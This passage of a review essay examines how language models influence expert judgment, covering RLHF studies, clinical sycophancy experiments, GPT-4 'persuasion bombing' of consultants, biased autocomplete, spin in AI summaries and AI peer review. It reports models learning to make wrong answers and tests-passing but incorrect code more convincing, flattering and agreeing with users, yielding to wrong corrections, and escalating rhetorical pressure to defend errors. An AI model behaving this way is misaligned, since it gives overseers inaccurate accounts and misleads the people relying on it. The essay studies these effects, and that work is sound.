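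Asking a model for evidence that supports a claim can produce a misleading answer even when the citations are real. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial of a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of showing a benefit, so across 40 such trials there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A physician who asks a model for evidence that the drug works could then receive a positive trial, quoted accurately. She could check the quotation against the paper and find it correct, but she would have to search for the other 39 trials to learn that the drug doesn't work.

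## Working with an assistant: agreement, pushback and drafting

In most of the experiments so far, researchers either gave the model a side to argue or gave the expert a finished answer to read. Specialists also work with assistants over many turns, telling the model what they think, disputing its replies and letting it finish their sentences. Nobody has asked the model to persuade them, but it can change their judgment, partly because of how developers train it.

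### Training for approval

Developers usually finish training a language model with some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's responses, and a second model learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to write responses that the second scores highly. The ratings are meant to measure quality, but a rater with only a few minutes will sometimes approve a wrong answer because it looks right, and the training then rewards that answer as much as a correct one.

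Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They used two models that are very small by current standards. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

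The table gives the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people approved. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
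| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' outputs overall, although these models were correct hardly more often. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking them. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

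Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot because it cited irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it kept to one answer, invented statistics that looked authoritative and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. The programming model learned to write incorrect programs that passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. Its code was also more tangled, so evaluators relied on those tests instead of reading it. On one problem, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's checks but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's checks but passed 58.3% of the official tests.

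A reader's false positive rate, the share of a model's errors she accepts as correct, can rise without the model becoming more misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and she catches 70 of them. If training removes 60 of the errors she would have caught, she still misses 30, but out of 40 rather than 100, so her false positive rate rises from 30% to 75%. In the study by Wen and colleagues, however, the models did not become noticeably more accurate, and their wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding answers for appearing correct.

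The experiment is now old and has other limits as evidence about experts. The evaluators were competent but had little time, and Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable people. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests rather than for winning human approval, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. The reading model, based on Meta's Llama 2, normally takes in at most 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time, while the passages averaged about 5,000. It may often have argued about a passage it couldn't see in full, and a model in that position can learn to give convincing answers more easily than correct ones.

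The mechanism could still apply to specialists, because they also have habitual checks. A statistician might always look first at the sample size and confidence intervals. If raters with the same habits helped train the model, its remaining errors will tend to be where she doesn't look.

The problem was harder to detect because nobody intended any deception. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The same method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

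Later studies have found related behaviour in much more capable models, but they tested finished products and so cannot isolate the effect of approval training. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, a column for the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, describes a study in *Science* that tested 11 leading models. The models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Participants trusted the flattering responses more and often called the models that gave them "objective" or "fair". The participants were not judging questions in their own field of work.

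### Agreement that looks like confirmation

For an expert, the main danger of sycophancy is probably agreement rather than compliments. A physician who suspects sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, might describe a patient to a model, mention her suspicion and ask what else it could be. If the model puts sarcoidosis at the top of its list, she may take this as a second opinion, even though the answer partly reflects the suspicion she mentioned.

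When a physician mentions a diagnosis before asking a model for a list of possibilities, its appearance on the list can be much weaker evidence. In an invented example, a model given no hint lists sarcoidosis for 60% of similar patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so seeing it on the list has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the physician mentions sarcoidosis first, the model might list it for 95% of the patients who have it and 80% of those who don't, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2. Starting from a probability of 50%, she should move to 54%, but she will move to 75% if she mistakes the list for an independent opinion.

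*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models adopt a clinician's views. The study used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models. The variants differed mainly in how much they reasoned before answering. Each variant analysed every case 20 times in each of three conditions: alone, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading list. The expert's list included the right diagnosis. To make the misleading list, the researchers deleted that diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

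Although instructed to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician, the models still copied a great deal. The share of responses containing at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. In a smaller test with notes by practising clinicians, GPT-4o's share rose from 12.6% to 75.2%.

When given the expert's list, all 21 variants included the right diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the variants reasoned better or copied from the list. A physician who already has the right diagnosis may become more confident after reading it again, but gains little else.

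The misleading list modestly reduced how often the variants included the right diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 without reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of its responses when it worked alone and in 65.1% after the misleading list, so a physician who had missed the diagnosis would still have found it in the model's answer about two times out of three.

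The harmful next steps are more worrying. Clinicians rated how much damage each could do, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 attempts. The average across all variants was 32.1%. On average, a variant repeated only 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its attempts. But a physician usually asks once, so she cannot tell a consistent recommendation from an occasional one. She can see when a model openly agrees with her, but not when a step it recommends came from her own notes.

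In another part of the study, the simulated clinician challenged the model's final diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model's was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model's was right. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how strongly a model's change of diagnosis suggests that the clinician is right.

| Model | Gave in to the right diagnosis | Gave in to a wrong diagnosis | Likelihood ratio |
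|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

Winning an argument with GPT-4o tells a physician essentially nothing. Lopez and colleagues call the reasoning versions of GPT-5 "dogmatic", since they usually held to their diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. That is a real fault, because they rejected nearly three quarters of valid corrections. But when they did give in, it meant more than it did with the models that gave in easily. (The cases in the two columns differ, and the ones a model first got wrong were probably harder, so the ratios are approximate.)

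To use these figures, a physician would need to know how a particular model behaves, and models differ in ways she could hardly predict. GPT-5, run without reasoning, was more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the user gave reasons for it (45.7%) than when the user merely asserted it (16.5%). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 42.9% acceptance when reasons were given and 73.9% when they were not. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as the judgment of an authority and examine an argument more critically, but they did not test this.

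They also did not have clinicians read the models' responses and make decisions, so the results show that apparent confirmation is often worth little, but not how often it misleads anyone. The trials in which physicians followed planted errors make harm plausible. An error that matches the physician's own suspicion may be harder to notice than one planted by a researcher, though this is a guess.

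When the researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, three models recovered the right diagnoses they had lost to the misleading list and kept the gains from the expert's list. A physician who is confidently wrong is unlikely to add such a statement. It is easier for her to write down her own diagnosis, ask the model for its list, and reveal hers only afterwards.

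### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of what happened when management consultants questioned an AI model's doubtful answers. Kate Kellogg of MIT, Steven Randazzo of Harvard and their colleagues followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and classified the rhetorical tactics in the model's replies.

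According to the researchers, the replies escalated in three stages when consultants tried to validate an answer:

1. GPT-4 restated its recommendation more forcefully and added a flood of statistics and other supporting information.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered her and assured her of its effort and openness, but kept its conclusion.
3. If she still objected, it drew on a wider range of tactics at once and mixed claims of credibility, logical argument and rapport.

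The researchers call the overall pattern "persuasion bombing" and sort its tactics by the three appeals of classical rhetoric. Appeals to credibility included showing calculations, apologising in ways that made an error sound minor, and suggesting that the consultant had failed to supply the data. Appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures that favoured the original conclusion. Appeals to emotion included praising the consultant's judgment and talking about what "we" had found.

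The consultant asked for justification, so in some of this the model was doing what she requested. If GPT-4's recommendation was right, defending it with more figures was also reasonable. This is a problem when the model defends a wrong answer in the same way, which Walsh says it did, because she then has more claims to check than before she questioned it.

Downes (2026), an education researcher, doubts that the task had a correct answer, and says that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor. His objection has some force. Although the researchers scored recommendations as correct or incorrect, the case was fictitious, and people can reasonably disagree about which brand a company should invest in. A task with a clearly wrong answer, such as an incorrect drug dose, would be a better test.

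Accounts of the study differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article, gives 244 consultants instead of 72. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* describes a related analysis, by many of the same researchers, in which 244 BCG employees used GPT-4 to choose between three brands of a fictional company. The 72 were probably the members of this group whose attempts at validation the researchers then studied. The tactics therefore come from 72 people's conversations, even when an article gives the larger number.

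The study counted the tactics that appeared in the replies, so it cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind. It had no comparison group of consultants whose challenges met with a neutral reassessment, so nobody knows what the consultants would have recommended without the escalation. Randazzo told Walsh that people end up persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the summary of an article by the researchers, says more cautiously that the extra data could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their judgment.

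The wider experiment at BCG, with more than 750 consultants, offers better evidence that GPT-4 affected decisions. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reports that consultants with AI were less likely to reach the correct solution on a task beyond the model's abilities. Tunguz, an investor who summarised the paper on his blog, puts the difference at 19 percentage points, a large effect on professionals doing a version of their own job. But the difference reflects having access to the model at all, and many consultants may have been misled by its first answer without challenging it.

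The consultants' working styles suggest the same. About 27% of the 244 handed nearly the whole task to GPT-4, and 60% worked with it throughout, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back. The other 14% asked it narrow questions, such as the formula for annual growth, and did the analysis themselves. This group made the most accurate recommendations. People chose their own style, so the difference may reflect ability, but it doesn't support the idea that arguing at length with a model is a good way to check its answers.

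GPT-4 was also an early model. Harvard's D^3 Institute notes in *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) that the first paper on the wider experiment appeared in September 2023. Even the 2026 articles therefore describe a model that is several generations old.

The age of the model matters because Lopez and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result with a newer one. In their simulations, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a clinician argued against it, whereas the model the consultants used kept its conclusions. One possible explanation is that the simulated clinicians argued for a specific alternative, while many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, which a model can supply without changing its answer. That can't be the whole explanation if some consultants also proposed alternatives, as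 State of AI says in its summary of the study. The models and the tasks also differed. A brand analysis gives a model many figures to select from, and the model can concede a detail ("You are correct in your assessment") while keeping its conclusion.

In both studies, the assistant's reply to a challenge is a poor guide to who is right. A consultant may conclude that the analysis is sound because the assistant defends it firmly, and a physician may conclude that her diagnosis is correct because the assistant gives in easily. The consultant would learn more by opening the spreadsheet, and the physician by ordering the test.

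### Assistants that draft

Writers have less to argue about when a model helps them draft, because it suggests the next few words and they accept, edit or ignore them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own attitudes.

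*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the assistant's opinion. Most did not notice the bias.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, is the drafting study that Requarth's column discusses. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested more than 2,500 people and found that participants' attitudes moved toward the side that the autocomplete favoured. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions among the topics. Others included fracking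 and genetically modified organisms.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased autocomplete suggestions moved opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale, roughly the same shift as a nine-minute conversation with a deliberately persuasive chatbot produced in the political experiments. The comparison is loose because the questions and scales differ and the half-point figure comes from a news aggregator. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than prewritten arguments did.

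Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among participants who used none of the suggested text. This is more striking because people who ignore every suggestion are presumably more likely than others to disagree with the assistant. Accepting suggestions may contribute to the effect, since people who have put their name to a sentence have some reason to believe it, but it can't explain all of it. Reading a suggestion while deciding what to write may be enough to bring its argument to mind.

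The researchers warned some participants about the possible bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning made a meaningful difference. Participants mostly described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. A general warning is little help to a writer because she can't correct for a bias unless she knows its direction and rough size.

Even people who know that praise is baseless may still be influenced by it. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment in which Fogg and Nass had a computer praise people for their performance in a guessing game. They told some participants that the praise had nothing to do with how they had played. Compared with people who received neutral feedback, these participants still felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought the computer was more competent.

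None of this evidence comes from specialists writing about their own subject. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recruited from online participant pools and asked about public controversies, many of which involve values. A plant geneticist using an assistant biased against genetically modified crops would probably recognise its claims and know the replies to them. The experiments are more relevant to what might happen when she writes the paragraph of a grant proposal on economic benefits, which is outside her specialty.

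Requarth, who writes about AI tools in science, argues that expertise protects people from bad suggestions but not from a change of focus. He describes a neuroscientist who gets AI feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried, because she feels free to reject it. But he says she can reject every comment and still come away thinking about different questions. Suppose the feedback is that her proposal barely covers sex differences. She may decide that this comment is wrong for the project and still spend two paragraphs defending her decision instead of addressing the weakness a colleague would have raised. The same could happen to a peer reviewer who receives AI comments on her report.

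A model's feedback could plausibly change what a scientist focuses on, but people want feedback to do that, and human colleagues' comments do it too. The change does harm only if the model's comments lead away from what matters, or if thousands of scientists receive the same ones. Requarth cites studies of other professionals and other influences as evidence. In one, a false listing price swayed estate agents with seven to nine years' experience as much as it swayed students. The students admitted that the price had affected them, but the agents mostly denied it. This is good evidence that experienced people can misjudge what influenced them, but weaker evidence about language models, because a listing price is a single number, while a comment on a proposal gives reasons that a scientist can assess.

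Knowing about AI may not help either. Requarth cites an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their results but judged them less accurately.

Scientists more often ask a model to revise a finished draft than to complete their sentences. In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer tested a situation closer to this with consumers, who wrote a message expressing an opinion and then saw a GPT-4 revision that was more positive or more negative. The revisions substantially influenced what people ended up communicating, especially when their original message was negative. This shows that writers let a model change the strength of what they say, whether or not their opinion changes.

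Requarth points out that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to look for shifts in their views that they haven't noticed. In a first trial, researchers could choose a live dispute in one discipline, have scientists draft a short commentary on it with either a neutral or a slanted assistant, and ask for their opinion a week later. If opinions on a 1-to-5 scale have a standard deviation of about one point, the trial would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. If expertise halves the effect, it would need about 256 in each group. Recruiting 500 specialists in one field would be hard, which may be partly why researchers keep testing the public.

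## The wording of scientific claims

A model that revises a paper can make a finding sound stronger or weaker without changing any of the data. Scientists did this to their own findings long before they had language models, so the best evidence of how it affects specialists comes from human-written abstracts.

### One result in three versions

Suppose researchers give 240 adults with migraine either a new drug or a placebo. The trial's primary outcome, the measure they chose in advance to judge the drug by, is the number of migraine days a month. It falls by 3.1 with the drug and by 2.6 with the placebo. The difference of 0.5 days has a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also record eight secondary outcomes, and one, sleep quality, improves significantly more with the drug.

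| Version | Text | What it invites the reader to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | In this trial, the drug did not significantly reduce migraine days compared with placebo. It may have improved sleep, one of eight secondary outcomes. | There is no good evidence yet that the drug helps with migraine, and the sleep result needs another trial. |
| Reordered | Patients taking the drug slept significantly better than those taking placebo, and had 3.1 fewer migraine days a month than before treatment. | The drug helps with both sleep and migraine. |
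| Generalised | The drug improves sleep and reduces migraine days, making it an important new option for people with migraine. | The drug works for patients in general, and doctors should consider prescribing it. |

Every statement in the reordered version is true, but it puts the favourable secondary outcome first and leaves out that the placebo group improved almost as much. It also omits how many outcomes the researchers tested. If the drug did nothing, at least one of eight independent outcomes would still significantly favour it about 18% of the time. The generalised version goes further by dropping "may", presenting a past result from one sample as a present-tense fact about everyone, and calling the drug important.

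Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results show. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts from heart trials whose primary outcomes were not significant. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials in myeloma, a blood cancer. The most common form in the myeloma trials was optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

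### Clinicians who read abstracts with spin

Researchers have rarely tested what spin does to readers. The systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* found only two such tests among 35 reports. One was a randomised trial by Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). Its 300 participants were clinicians who had published randomised trials, worked on them as investigators or reviewed applications for French national grants.

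The researchers started with 30 published abstracts of cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant benefit on its primary outcome, and all of the abstracts contained spin. The researchers wrote a version of each without the spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length and replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A". Half of the clinicians then read an abstract with spin and half read one without. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives their average ratings on scales from 0 to 10:

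| Rating | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the treatment to patients | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 |
| Rigour of the trial | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 |
| Importance of the trial | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 (not significant) |
| Interest in another trial of the treatment | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 (not significant) |

The clinicians rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but they still rated the treatments as more beneficial. The effect on perceived benefit was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35 points. Patients and carers may be easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) found that spin in news stories about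 treatments raised the benefit they perceived by 1.7 to 2.3 points. However, news stories differ from abstracts in many ways, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

The two groups in the clinicians' trial also saw different evidence, as well as different wording. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints one of the trial's pairs of abstracts, about a comparison of two breast cancer treatments in 400 patients. The original authors concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B" and offered patients an additional option. Boutron's team changed this to "not more effective" and added figures on deaths and on how long patients stayed on treatment before it failed. The rewritten conclusion is not perfectly neutral either, because the data were compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one, and so do not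 rule out a real advantage for treatment A.

Physicians may resist overstatement better when they can see the main result. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, describe a trial in which 567 Japanese primary care physicians rated the validity of an abstract's conclusion from 0 to 10. About half read an overstated conclusion. The researchers made sure these abstracts reported the primary outcome, so a careful reader could spot the mismatch. On average, the overstatements did not mislead the physicians, but 44% of those who read one gave it at least five points, compared with 57% of those who read a sound conclusion.

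Physicians who had led a clinical study were more sceptical of both kinds of abstract. Of these physicians, 33% gave an overstated conclusion at least five points and 50% gave a sound one at least five, compared with 51% and 60% of the other physicians. Research experience seems to have made physicians stricter and slightly better at telling the two apart. Physicians who had graduated longer ago were more likely to accept an overstatement, which Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest reflects changes in Japanese medical training.

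A physician can only make this check if the text she reads includes the primary outcome. An AI summary may leave it out.

### Broader conclusions in AI summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models preserve the scope of the findings they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They then looked for three changes:

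- A statement about a specific number or group became a generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached ("statins reduce heart attacks").
- A past-tense result became a present-tense one.
- A description of a result became a recommendation.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the sample, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for a simple summary of each abstract, 65 of the summaries contained one, and the number rose to 80 when they told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models in the main analysis, this instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

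Human experts were more careful than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of clinical articles with those that specialists wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source rather than with the wider evidence, so these figures do not measure how often the summaries were wrong. A present-tense claim about statins, for example, may be justified by that wider evidence. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier.

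Models can also pass on the authors' spin. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the 60 cancer abstracts from Boutron's study and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than the 0.71 points it had added to the clinicians' ratings. The researchers then had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, and three models rated the treatments based on these summaries. The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. People might have reacted less strongly to the same summaries, but a reader who sees only the summary has little chance of noticing the spin. Some models can detect it when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts as having spin or not.

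### How specialists read general statements

A broad statement misleads a specialist only if she takes it at face value. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how 192 laypeople, 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees and two AI models read such statements. Most of the experts were psychologists or biomedical researchers. Everyone rated 18 one-sentence findings from those two fields. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"), and the researchers randomly assigned the form each participant saw.

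The table shows how ratings of generics differed from laypeople's, on scales from 1 to 5.

| | How broadly the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Specialists discounted general statements, while the models gave them more weight than laypeople did. This difference may cause misunderstandings. For example, a biomedical researcher who approves a model's generic summary of her paper may assume that readers will infer the limits she has in mind, but a policymaker may not infer them.

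The specialists were also more sensitive to tense. Changing a generic statement to the past tense lowered ratings of how broadly a finding applied, and the drop was larger than laypeople's by 0.49 points for psychologists and 0.24 points for biomedical researchers. Both groups of specialists also found the past tense relatively more credible than laypeople did. Bold wording may therefore make a claim sound broader to specialists without making it more believable.

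Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how they rated generics. The sample of these scientists was too small for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that expertise protects people mainly within their own field.

This experiment comes closest to testing wording alone, because each finding stayed the same while its form changed. But a psychologist who rates "people overestimate how much gossiping encourages self-disclosure" as broad in scope may be reporting what the sentence means rather than what she believes. She also saw no data, and people rather than models wrote the sentences.

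When Peters and colleagues asked participants how they would report a significant result of medium size, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, often on the grounds that it was direct and easier for non-experts to use.

### Changes in scientific prose

Some published research has become less hedged since ChatGPT appeared. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in abstracts on machine learning and language processing, a drop of 22.8%. The absolute change is small, at about one fewer hedge in every 12 abstracts of 200 words. Stock phrases changed much more. Occurrences of "existing methods often" rose about tenfold, although the later set of abstracts was only 1.7 times as large.

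A comparison over time can't show that models caused the change, since the topics and the strength of the results may have changed too. The trend may also be limited to computer science. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a model to rate the strength of claims and found large differences between fields, with the strongest claims in the formal sciences.

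In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) tracked changes in style across 37,760 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2024, and had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers that predate ChatGPT. Words became longer and more formal both in the papers over time and in GPT-3.5's versions, which also used a narrower vocabulary than the originals. This overlap is good evidence that models caused part of the change in style, but it does not show that they made the claims stronger.

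Newer models can also weaken claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the revisions contained no more unsupported qualifications than the originals. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, it softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%. Most other models almost never retracted a claim in a single revision, but three recent GPT models retracted 11% to 25% of the claims when they reviewed a draft and then revised it. In one case, the authors wrote that their network "has better stability properties", and the revision read "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

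Many of the retractions were improvements. Two PhD students checked Astra's revisions against the full papers and agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Both considered 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. However, both judged 36 of the 60 added qualifications they checked to be redundant.

The extra caution made the authors seem less certain to four senior PhD students in computer science, who read paragraphs that Astra had either polished or revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 out of 5 for the polished versions and 3.38 for the revised ones. The sample is tiny, and the students did not rate whether the claims were true.

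A paper's hedges used to give a specialist some idea of how sure its authors were. The hedges now also depend on which AI model the authors used and what they asked it to do, so the specialist has to rely more on the results.

### What readers of AI-edited abstracts judged

Two larger studies asked specialists to assess abstracts that models had written or edited. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues paid 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each for a hypothetical conference. Each abstract was either the published version or one that GPT-4o had written for the same paper, and some participants learned which kind they had. Participants earned a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted an abstract picked at random from their three.

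The 159 reviewers were mostly graduate students in relevant fields. They saw the edited abstract next to the published one and judged whether it did justice to the original research idea. Three reviewers voted on each abstract:

| Starting text | Editors not told the source | Editors told the source |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 73.0% accepted | 73.6% accepted |
| GPT-4o abstract | 70.6% accepted | 77.3% accepted |

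None of the differences was statistically significant, which suggests that researchers can bring a model's draft up to the standard of a published abstract. But the reviewers had no reason to ask whether the research was right, because they earned a bonus for scores close to those of the other reviewers.

Editors who did not know the source changed about 63 fewer characters on average in GPT-4o's abstracts than in the published ones, and found GPT-4o's more readable. Editors with doctorates, however, changed GPT-4o's abstracts more than the published ones. Less experienced researchers may have taken the fluency of GPT-4o's text as a sign that it needed less work.

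*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 readers with some training in machine learning, most of whom held or were pursuing a doctorate. For each paper, the readers compared the original abstract, a version edited by a small Llama model and a version the model wrote from the full paper. They preferred the edited version 45% of the time and each of the other two 27% to 28% of the time.

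Most of that preference came from readers who knew which version was which, and who chose the edited abstract 55% of the time. Readers who did not know showed no significant preference among the three. They guessed an abstract's source correctly 35 times out of 98, about as often as expected by chance. The headline figure may therefore reflect the appeal of an abstract that combines human and AI work more than its wording. The readers rated how trustworthy the abstracts seemed, but nobody checked whether they trusted accurate claims more than inaccurate ones.

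In a smaller test, Miletić and Falk hid the source and showed 20 language-processing researchers pairs of original and AI-improved passages. The researchers found the improved passages clearer and more exciting on average. The difference in trustworthiness was very small and just missed statistical significance.

### Testing rewording alone

Nobody has yet shown that AI rewording alone changes specialists' belief in a technical claim. Boutron's team changed clinicians' views of a treatment, but people wrote the abstracts, which also differed in content. Peters and colleagues changed only the wording, but people wrote those versions too, and readers saw single sentences without data. The studies of AI-edited abstracts measured style, trust or fidelity to an original.

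A better experiment would start with trial findings that larger trials later confirmed or overturned. A model would write restrained, confident and heavily hedged versions of each trial's abstract, with the same results in the same order. Independent experts would then check that the versions differ only in wording. *Style over Substance?* (2026) contains instructions for this kind of confident rewriting, though the readers in that study are AI reviewers.

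Specialists who did not know the later results would each read one version. They would estimate the probability that the treatment works in a named group of patients and say whether they would prescribe it. Because the researchers would know which findings held up, they could tell whether confident wording had made readers' estimates more or less accurate. They could then show everyone the full table of results and ask again, to see whether the wording still affected the answers.

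Finding enough specialists would be difficult. If rewording had as large an effect as spin did in Boutron's trial, researchers would need about 250 specialists per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If wording accounts for only half of that effect, they would need about 1,000 per version, or fewer if each specialist read several abstracts.

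## Peer review: AI advice to reviewers and AI reviewers

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, a few specialists read it, list its strengths and weaknesses, and usually give it a score. Large computer science conferences publish full papers and can be as prestigious as journals. At these conferences, a senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

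Language models already take part in much of peer review. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, in which a detector classified about 21% of the reviews as written entirely by AI and more than half as involving some AI use. Journals have different rules on this. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts, while Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, bars them from uploading any part of a manuscript to AI tools.

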